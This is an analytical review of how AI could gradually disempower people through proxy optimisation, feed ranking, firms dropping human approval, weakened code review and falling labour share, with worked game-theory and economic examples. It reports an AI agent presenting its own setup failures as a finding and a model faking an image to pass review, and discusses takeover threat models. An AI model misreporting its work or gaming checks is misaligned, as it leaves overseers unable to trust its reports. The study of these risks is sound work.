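
Social media offers evidence from a system that real people use. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the platform's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in a single random order.

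The tweets the ranking selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents. Readers wanted to see the ranking's selection slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), but wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflected users' behaviour but, at least in politics, not their stated preferences. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. The study also measured reactions at only one time, so it cannot show lasting harm. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods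 of up to three months.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar split in data from autumn 2024. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and used a language model to identify the values in the posts they were shown. The accounts people chose to follow tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, while the posts the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

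Epstein and colleagues suspect that X shows users more posts that annoy them because its software favours posts likely to get replies. The software weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and people often reply to posts that annoy them. It would count an angry reply as interest and show the user more of the same, which would draw more angry replies. This is a plausible account of how optimisation can go wrong without anyone intending it, but Epstein and colleagues have not tested it causally, and their engagement data came from only 149 people.

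### What trial and error needs to know

These systems needed only feedback, not an understanding of their subjects. Llama could learn that customers like silicone without knowing how silicone feels, and X's ranking could learn that angry people post more without a theory of anger. Christiano argues that helping Bob decide how to vote is different, because it requires understanding why a piece of help would lead to a good outcome, and even understanding how to learn from new data.

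If he is right, the world-model objection may count against the sceptics who raise it, because a weak world model would widen the gap between what is measured and what is wanted. AI systems with a poor grasp of causes would still be good at raising sales, clicks and satisfaction scores, but of little help in judging, for example, whether a school is educating its pupils. A ministry that bought such systems would improve quickly at what it could count and hardly at all at the rest. It would then be tempted to give more money and attention to the work where the software showed results.

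The sceptics have a point about several of Christiano's worst examples, including extortion and regulatory capture, because these require some prediction of what the other side will do. A system cannot learn to capture a regulator by trial and error if its first clumsy bribe ends in a prosecution. Systems with a weak world model might get no further than misleading advertisements, which are harmful but familiar.

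A better world model would not solve this problem by itself. A system that could predict voters like Bob but was still optimised for votes would just win more votes. El and Zou's text feedback is a small test of this, because it taught models to predict the audience's reasons as well as its choices. On average, models trained this way beat the untrained ones by a wider margin than models that had learned from choices alone. What they had learned about the audience made them better at pleasing it, but no more truthful.

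### Repairs to the measure

People notice when a measure goes wrong, and they often fix it. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms now survey users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers, and use those predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can improve user retention. The surveys probably bring the rankings closer to what people want. But retention, which gives platforms a reason to keep the surveys, is also a proxy. If ranking by survey answers began to drive users away, a platform would have to choose between the surveys and retention.

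Milli and colleagues tested a fix by taking the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and picking the ten that person most wanted to see. The new list contained less anger and partisanship, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side remained about as common as before. They then broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostile content without filling the list with tweets from the reader's own side.

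This is good evidence that people can keep correcting their proxies, though the pool of tweets was tiny. The researchers caught the side effect because they asked about hostility as well as preference. Catching it took 806 people, each answering questions about some 20 tweets. An institution that records only its target has no other data to check that target against.

A developer can limit the effect of heavy-tailed errors by capping the score, so that no single mistake counts for much. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap would ruin a stock-trading system, because real financial returns are also heavy-tailed and the system would stop accounting for enormous gains and losses. Developers can also ban some uses outright. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, OpenAI's service rejected the job, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social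 media.

Christiano expects that once society becomes too complex for people to work out repairs themselves, they will use trial and error for that too, and the search for repairs will then optimise some easily measured objective. Millions of systems, each optimising something simple, will obstruct large attempts at reform. He doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People will be getting richer for a time, and thoughtful observers will disagree about whether the situation is good. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

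No experiment bears on this last step, and repairs would have no reason to fall behind if AI improved human judgement as fast as it improved the search for loopholes. It could help people find loopholes by, for instance, reading every complaint that a police force receives. But detecting that a loophole is being exploited may be harder than exploiting it. A system that lowers the crime figures gets quick feedback. There is no running score for recognising that a falling figure conceals unreported crime, which requires knowing how victims, officers and forms affect one another. A weak world model would therefore hinder an AI auditor more than the AI it audits. Auditors can narrow this difference by planting known frauds and counting how many the software catches, although this trains it to catch the kinds of fraud that someone has already thought of.

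### Agents who know more than their employers

Economists have studied a similar problem, the principal-agent problem, for decades. A principal, such as a shareholder or a client, hires an agent who knows things the principal does not and may use that knowledge for private benefit, called an agency rent. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objects that Christiano's scenarios do not fit this literature. Armstrong's (2019) reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, quotes Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom. Hanson argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a smarter agent.

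The example is a good one, because clients routinely rely on doctors, lawyers and pilots who know far more than they do, and are usually better off for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) also treats principal-agent theory and the common law of agency as a robust framework for many of the problems that AI agents raise. Christiano grants that in the short run his proxies would look much like lobbying or ordinary agency problems, so the disagreement is about whether they would stay that way.

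Armstrong replies that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from doing the same. He does not think people can count on this. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, conclude that the literature shows neither that smarter agents are dangerous nor that they are safe. Economists' models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and the models' conclusions tend to change when the assumptions do. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure of what could go wrong.

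The young monarch can dismiss a bad steward and hire a rival, but this helps only if the child can tell which of them governs better. If the child judges them by their reports, competition will improve the reports but not necessarily the governing. El and Zou's models were in the stewards' position, since their audience chose between rival messages and had no other information about the product.

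A monarch who relies on a steward's reports can still learn of some failures without the steward, such as an empty granary or a lost war. Many modern institutions have similar checks. A bank with fictitious profits eventually runs out of cash, and a survey of crime victims can contradict the police, provided that the police do not run it. But if voters do not understand the laws they live under, there may never be a comparable event that reveals it.

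## Why firms and agencies hand decisions to AI

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives for firms to hand important decisions to AI. They expect firms to do so even if the software is hard to judge from its own reports, which would be a good reason to keep a person in charge.

### Four incentives

Kulveit and colleagues begin with competitive pressure. They expect AI systems to eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resource use, so firms that keep strict human oversight will lose business and perhaps become unable to compete. This pressure depends on how good the systems become. If software chooses worse suppliers than a purchasing manager does, the firm that keeps its manager has the advantage.

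Another incentive is that AI is easier to scale than a human workforce. A firm that needs another experienced accountant has to find one or spend years training one, but it can add another copy of a program just by paying for more computing. The copies work through the night and in every country, and developers can update them much faster than people can retrain. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour firms that can grow this way. But copies also share their faults. Ten copies of one program are likely to misjudge the same supplier at the same time, whereas ten purchasing managers will make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out.

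Gaps in regulation add to AI's advantage. An employer has to respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, and the worker pays income tax. A firm that uses software instead avoids these costs, but it still has to honour its contracts and obey consumer law. Kulveit and colleagues therefore overstated the gap when they wrote in January 2025 that AI systems operate in a "regulatory vacuum". Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 and the employer pays another $4,000 in contributions. Software that costs $42,000 is more expensive than the clerk's salary but $2,000 cheaper than employing the clerk, so the employer can save money by switching even if the software does the job no better.

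The last incentive arises because firms and individuals invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace. A law firm that expects software to draft its contracts within five years may hire fewer trainees now, and students may choose other careers. Five years later, the firm has too few experienced lawyers to manage without the software. This can happen even if sceptics are right about the limits of language models, because managers' expectations are enough to start the process.

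### A game between two firms

In a made-up example of competitive pressure, two rival firms use software to propose decisions, and a person at each firm approves every proposal. Each firm earns 10. If one firm drops human approval, it moves faster and takes some of its rival's customers, so it earns 13 and the rival earns 6. If both drop it, both move faster, but a price war cuts their earnings to 8 each.

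A firm earns more by dropping approval whatever its rival does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps approval, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival drops it. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Two firms that make no mistakes will therefore both drop approval and earn 8 each, although both would have preferred to stay at 10.

However, the software will make some errors that a person would have caught. Let L be the expected loss from these errors, which a firm pays only if it has dropped approval. One firm's earnings are then:

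| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | 10 | 6 |
| Firm drops approval | 13 − L | 8 − L |

If its rival keeps approval, a firm earns more by dropping it when L is below 3. If its rival has dropped approval, the firm earns more by dropping it too only when L is below 2. So both firms drop approval when L is below 2, and both keep it when L is above 3. When L is between 2 and 3, each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other. At an L of 2.5, for example, a firm that drops approval alone earns 10.5 instead of 10, but if its rival has already dropped it, the firm earns 5.5 by doing the same and 6 by keeping it.

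The world-model objection holds in this game when a system's errors are large. A system that predicts consequences badly has a high L, and neither firm hands its decisions to a system with an L above 3. But at an L of 1.9, both firms still drop approval, and each ends up with 6.1, less than they would with a more accurate system.

The example assumes that the firms can't make an agreement, that no regulator requires human approval, and that customers care only about price and speed. The result could change if some customers would pay extra for human judgement. Suppose their loyalty meant that the only firm to keep approval earned 9 instead of 6. Dropping approval would no longer be the dominant strategy, even with flawless software, and a firm that kept approval could survive alongside one that dropped it.

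### Errors that outsiders pay for

L includes only the losses that reach the firm. Suppose each firm's software causes 10 units of expected damage without human approval, and the firm pays for 15% of it through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. L is then 1.5, so both firms drop approval and earn 6.5 each. Outsiders bear the other 17 units of damage. The firms and outsiders together lose 4, compared with a gain of 20 when both firms kept approval. If the firms had to pay for more than 30% of the damage, both would keep human approval.

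Sometimes the business that makes an error bears almost all of the loss. The Stockholm café paid for the 120 eggs that Mona ordered. In Project Vend, Anthropic's shop experiment, the discount codes that Claude kept offering reduced the shop's revenue. An owner sees such losses in the accounts and can respond. By contrast, a firm whose software rejects a good job applicant loses one candidate and usually never finds out, while the applicant may lose a year's income.

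Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which employers screen job applicants with software that predicts whether a person will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. Police officers use the same software to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more of these people. The software is then trained on these arrests, which seem to confirm its predictions. The original error does the employers little harm, and it no longer shows in the data.

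Government agencies can be in the same position as these employers, even though they rarely have competitors. They have a budget and a queue of cases, and the people they serve cannot go elsewhere. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses a family's $6,000 claim. If one in ten refused families appeals and each appeal costs the office $500, the office spends an average of $50 on appeals per mistake, and it saves $6,000 whenever a family doesn't appeal. Courts, legislators and journalists can make such errors more expensive for the office, but usually only after many families have lost money.

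An AI's poor world model deters a firm or agency from delegating to it only when that organisation bears the harm from the AI's errors. A chemical company that could lose a reactor will hesitate longer than a lender whose software turns away good borrowers. This weakens the objection that AI needs physical competence to disempower people, because a firm bears the damage when it mishandles its own stock or machinery, while many errors of paperwork and judgement harm outsiders.

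### Companies that trade mainly with one another

Critch and Russell's production web depends as much on firms' choice of trading partners as on rivalry, because its automated firms prefer to buy from and sell to one another.

Suppose an order for a machine passes through six companies, and a manager in each takes a day to approve it. The first company to drop this approval cuts the total from six days to five. Once five companies have dropped it, the remaining one-day delay comes entirely from the sixth, and the other five have a strong reason to replace that company with an automated supplier. The last company to keep its manager's approval therefore faces far more pressure to drop it than the first company did.

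Each company that drops human approval raises the gain from doing the same for its trading partners, whereas in the two-firm game a rival's decision to drop approval reduces that gain from 3 to 2. If automated partners bring an extra 2 units to any firm that deals without human approval, both thresholds in the game rise by 2. Both firms then replace human approval with software that has an L of 3.5, which neither would have trusted before.

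Not every market rewards speed this much. A buyer of bridge parts may wait a week for a supplier whose engineers check the steel. The pressure to hand decisions to AI should be strongest where deals are frequent and small and the goods are easy to inspect.

In the story, the companies' software imitated human business leaders and so learned to pursue a vague mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. When officials try to audit the companies, they find few records that a person could follow. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees on the answer, people need the companies' facilities to survive. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and end up protecting the trees.

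The preference for fast partners does not require robots, since negotiating, ordering and invoicing are cognitive work. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a similar fictional story, which begins with language models handling business correspondence as standard practice in many industries by 2026. The later stages do require robots. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and after 2030 robots with legal rights become the world's main producers and consumers. It is only then that covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food in many regions. Without robots, automated companies could still trade mainly with one another, but they would have to pay people for physical work, and those people would keep buying food.

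### How well agents do paid work

Whether firms would be wise to delegate today depends on how often AI agents get real work right. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the briefs and files from 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers, had already completed. The projects included 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. They had taken the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and had cost $632.60 on average. Human evaluators compared each result with the professional's version and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

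Less than a year later, the best score was six times as high. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. A client who tried Fable 5 on every project, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, would save about $100 in freelancer fees per project on average (15.8% of $632.60, if its successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects). But each attempt had a budget of up to $150, and someone would still have to check the results, so trying it on every project would not be worthwhile.

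Handing over selected kinds of work could pay off much sooner. AI agents' earliest successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The agents' success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, so a client can't choose suitable work by its length. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

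Nearly half of the failed projects in the early tests were of poor quality, and over a third were incomplete. In 14.8%, the parts did not match, as when a house's design changed from one 3D view to the next. The coherence objection predicts such mismatches, which a client who looked at only one view would miss.

The index leaves out physical work, direct contact with clients, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the remaining tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since tested models on work its own staff do regularly, which requires more context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65%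 of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the results on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November 2026, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

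Epoch has nevertheless partly automated one step in its daily work, drawing basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually draw an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch also removed that task from the test. The average score is therefore a poor guide to how much delegation is happening. If Epoch removes each task once a model masters it, the models will keep failing the test however much work Epoch hands over.

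Models score higher when a program can check the outcome. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best models pass 42% to 46% of 122 verifiable professional tasks. The comparison with the Remote Labor Index is loose because the tasks and models differ, but it fits Epoch's experience that models do better on clearly defined work than on work that requires judgement.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a much vaguer task. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, told the model Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Nearly all of this material was text, which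 should suit a language model. The example is evidence only that the model can plan a business, which is much easier than earning money from one.

### How human approval shrinks

Software companies keep detailed records of who wrote and approved each change to their code, so they offer some of the best evidence of what happens when a firm delegates on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which over 70% of developers used AI daily in 2026. Some employers require it. Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well, and Coinbase fired engineers who had not adopted it. The evidence that the tools raise productivity was mixed. In experiments they made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, but in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers, those who used AI were 19% slower. The employers were acting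 partly on expected gains, as the disinvestment argument predicts.

He and colleagues followed one mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adoption. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and AI tools wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the period.

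How much of this rise the tools caused is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt them and how heavily to use them. The main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit its developers' spending on AI.

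The effect on human approval is clearer. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

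In the two-firm game, a firm either keeps approval or drops it, but in this company approval weakened gradually as the volume of work outgrew the people who checked it. For about half of all changes, approval became just a click. The official target was the number of accepted pull requests, which reflected the increase in output but not the fact that people were checking less of it.

The company did not reverse a larger share of its code changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. If AI review catches most of what human reviewers would have caught, the company's L is low and its choice was sensible, but its records can't yet show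 whether that is the case.

Open-source projects, where volunteers and companies develop code in public, show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review in the AI-related projects of 224 organisations. People continued to review about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the tools appeared, so AI did not cause all of the difference. In another study of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests written with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors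 with little responsibility for the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

Firms that replace human reviewers with AI reviewers need to know how good the AI reviewers are. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its pass rate on older models matched the human reviewers' rate of about 3%. On two newer models, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed far more projects than people had: 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file could see how crude the 3D model was.

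A firm with such a judge would underestimate its losses most when it switched to a newer model, which is probably when it would be most tempted to delegate more. Code may be easier to check than a bathroom design, because a program can test it. But a firm chooses according to its estimate of L, and if software also produces that estimate, a poor world model may both raise L and make the estimate too low.

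### Taking decisions back

A firm that discovers its mistake may still not reverse it. Suppose both firms in the game dropped approval because they thought L was 1, but L turns out to be 4. Each now earns 4. To restore approval, a firm has to spend 3 on hiring and training reviewers. If one firm does this alone, it earns 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 it earns now. So neither firm restores approval, although neither would have dropped it if they had known that L was 4. A firm would restore approval alone only if L exceeded 5.

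Both firms would gain by restoring approval together, since each would then earn 7. But if only one restored it, the other would earn 9, so they would need a binding agreement or a law. Critch and Russell's characters face the same problem and cannot agree on when to slow down.

How hard it is to restore human approval depends on what has happened to the people who used to do the work. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills developers need to evaluate and correct its output. The company they studied could still have reversed course, since it had more reviewers at the end than at the beginning. None of these studies follows a firm that tried to restore human approval, so the difficulty in practice is unknown. Epoch could immediately go back to drawing all its own charts because it still employs people who know how. A firm that had dismissed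 such people would have to hire replacements, and would struggle to find any if other firms had also stopped training people.

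## Workers' bargaining power when only cognitive work is automated

When a firm replaces its reviewers with software, it loses a check on its decisions and the reviewers lose their wages. Kulveit and colleagues treat the lost wages as a danger in their own right, because most people influence the economy through what they earn and spend.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from two figures for the United States. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Much of this is the same money, counted once when people earn it and again when they spend it. Firms therefore depend on people to make their products and to buy them. If AI replaces human labour, the money stops going mainly to workers. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households will have less to spend, and firms will have less reason to make what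 households want. Workers would also lose the leverage they get from refusing jobs, because an industry that harms society could easily staff itself with competent software.

Kulveit and colleagues think earlier machines did not have this effect on workers' bargaining power because they made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, and AI can increasingly make that decision too.

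*Gradual Disempowerment* compares AI with human workers on cognitive work, but it describes an outcome in which the labour share tends towards zero. That would normally require machines to lay bricks and change dressings as well. The paper's graph, which follows simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), shows the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do falling to zero. If AI took over office work but not building, nursing and repairs, workers' income would depend on how well more office work could make up for a shortage of physical work.

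### An economy with two kinds of work

Suppose an economy produces output from cognitive work, C, and physical work, P, which count equally. At first, people do all the work, and C and P are both 1. AI then takes over the cognitive work and raises C to 10, while P stays at 1. Each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from one input to another when prices change. If cognitive work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, buyers use 0.5% more of it relative to physical work when the elasticity is 0.5, and 2% more when it is 2. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are called complements, as in a hospital that still needs nurses however many diagnoses it can get. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, as when a video call replaces a business trip.

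If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work (C) and physical work (P) is 0.5, output is 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/P). With C at 10 and P at 1, that is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8, and physical workers receive 0.5/0.55 of it, or 91%. At an elasticity of 2, output is (0.5√C + 0.5√P)², or 4.3, and physical workers receive 24%. The shares differ because buyers use ten times as much cognitive work only if its relative price falls. At an elasticity of 0.5 the price has to fall 100-fold, so buyers spend a tenth as much on cognitive work as on physical work. At an elasticity of 2 it falls only 3.2-fold, so they spend 3.2 times as much on cognitive work as on physical work.

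The people who used to do the cognitive work will look for other jobs. If they all move into physical work and double P, the results are as follows:

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before they move | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Physical workers' share of income | 91% | 24% |
| Output after they move | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Physical workers' share of income | 83% | 31% |
| Pay per worker, compared with before AI | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

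All workers are better off than before, even at the higher elasticity. But they used to receive all the income and now receive 31% of it, which is relative disempowerment. This share keeps shrinking as C grows, so if cognitive work is a good enough substitute for physical work, the labour share can approach zero without any robots. If the two are complements, it can approach zero only if physical work is automated.

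The example is too favourable to physical workers because it assumes they need no tools. Suppose instead that physical output comes from workers and tools, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and that nobody builds more tools when the displaced workers arrive. Doubling the number of workers then raises physical output by only a third, and the owners of the tools receive two thirds of the income from physical work. If cognitive and physical work are complements (elasticity 0.5), pay per physical worker rises 1.4-fold instead of 2.8-fold. If they are substitutes (elasticity 2), it falls by 17%. A shortage of tools such as diggers and vans could therefore hurt workers badly even if no machine could do their jobs.

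### Why income and leverage can part ways

Wages are a poor measure of workers' leverage. In the version without tools, if C reaches 100 after the displaced workers have moved, pay per worker is about four times its original level whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. But at an elasticity of 0.5, workers receive 98% of all income, so firms would sell nearly everything to them. At an elasticity of 2, workers receive only 12%, and firms would sell mostly to the owners of AI systems.

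A wage also reflects what one more worker adds, rather than what all the workers add together. With C at 10, P at 2 and an elasticity of 2, workers receive 31% of income. Output would fall by about 3% if a tenth of them stayed at home, and by just over half, from 5.2 to 2.5, if they all did. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would fall to zero if they all stayed at home. Workers who can act together may therefore have more leverage than their pay suggests, but a single van driver among millions has little, however much drivers earn as a group.

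Software can weaken individual workers' bargaining power without automating their physical work. The AI agents in the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café already recruit people and give them instructions. If an AI system can talk an unskilled person through repairing a boiler, customers still need someone to do the repair, but they have many more people to choose from. Plumbers' pay might hold up for a while in a growing economy, even though each plumber would be easier to replace.

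### How much work needs a body

Estimates of how much work people can do remotely depend on whether they count workers or tasks. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites a finding that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an estimate by Barnett that people could do 34% of US job tasks remotely. The two figures are compatible because a teacher who taught by video in 2020 counts as a teleworker, even though much of a teacher's job, such as keeping order in a classroom, is harder or impossible to do by video. The count of tasks is the better guide to the labour share, because an employer who automates a third of a job still has to hire someone for the rest.

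Kording and Marinescu report that in 2023, about 30% of American workers had to use their feet or legs on the job, and 34% did not use a keyboard. Manual occupations accounted for 44% of jobs but 30% of earnings. If physical work in the two-input example starts with 30% of income rather than half, physical workers receive 81% of income at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12% at an elasticity of 2, before anyone changes jobs. The elasticity matters much more than the starting share.

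The elasticity also limits how much the economy can grow. Grey and Segerie report Barnett's estimate that automating remote work alone could make the economy two to ten times as large. If remote tasks start with 34% of income and the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only about half. If all the displaced workers also moved into physical jobs, output could reach 2.3 times its old level. A doubling is therefore possible when cognitive and physical work are complements, but a tenfold increase would need much easier substitution or far more physical capital.

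### Returns to intelligence

Kording and Marinescu build their model around this limit, which they call intelligence saturation. They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do virtually, and a physical sector, whose work requires someone to be present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both are intellectually demanding. In their view, intelligence makes physical means more efficient but cannot replace them. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* compares this to a baseball batter, who could not hit a ball that was out of reach even with an infinitely powerful brain.

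How strongly this limit applies depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, a middle estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligent one. At 0.6, physical workers in the two-input example would receive 82% of income before anyone changed jobs. But the 0.6 is borrowed by analogy, and any value below 1 guarantees saturation in their model. They grant that technology may raise the elasticity over time by turning physical tasks into virtual ones, for example if a patient can use a phone instead of visiting a clinic.

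Their main simulation holds the amounts of AI and physical capital fixed while AI takes over more of the intelligence tasks. Wages first rise because output grows, then fall because workers crowd into the physical sector. Marinescu expects wage growth to slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and level off some time after AI has taken over the whole intelligence sector. Workers then benefit from cheap intelligence even though they no longer supply any. In both cases machines do no additional physical work, and the main difference is whether AI becomes abundant quickly enough to offset the crowding.

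Kording and Marinescu cite several pieces of evidence for saturation. Among the highest earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. The number of researchers has grown while research productivity has fallen by 8% to 10% a year. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. None of this evidence measures what happens when AI does the thinking in every sector at once. Research productivity may also have fallen only because the easy discoveries came first.

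### Four paths for wages

In their main model, Korinek and Suh break all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. By this measure, walking over rough ground is harder than adding up a spreadsheet. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. The model has no separate sector for physical work and no separate cost for robot hardware, so it treats physical work as cognitive work that takes a lot of computing.

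In a business-as-usual scenario, there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be, so people always have some left to do. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise nearly as fast. In two other scenarios, machines become able to do every task, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Wages collapse before machines can do every task, after only about three years in the faster scenario. In the 20-year scenario, output then grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat, so the labour share roughly halves every four years.

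The remaining scenario is closest to an economy in which AI automates only cognitive work. AI takes over many tasks within a few years, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, as they do under rapid full automation, but start to recover around the ninth year.

Wages can collapse even while some tasks remain that only people can do, if the economy has too few machines. When machines can do most tasks but are in short supply, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and an hour of their work earns only what an extra machine would earn. As owners build more machines, people return to the tasks that only they can do, and their labour becomes scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which pulls wages down, and the accumulation of capital, which pushes them up.

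Even in this model, wages can rise while the labour share of output falls towards zero. Suppose that machines take over 12% of the remaining human tasks every year, and that saving and productivity have the values Korinek and Suh use. By their formulas, wages then grow by 12% a year for ever, but output grows by 18%. (Their paper gives the limit of the labour share in this case as one rather than zero, which doesn't fit its own growth rates.) This path requires machines to keep taking over physical tasks, since the part of the economy that only people can run gets smaller every year.

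Society can also choose to keep some jobs human, perhaps those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh find that if enough work is reserved for people in this way, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. They also find that a shortage of a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, worsens the outlook for wages. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled may earn ever more while most people's work loses its value.

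### What the labour market shows so far

Under Kording and Marinescu's assumptions, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers employed in the intelligence sector falls, so that share is worth watching. A fall would not prove that wages were about to drop, because higher output could offset it. But if the share holds steady, automation is not yet pushing wages down.

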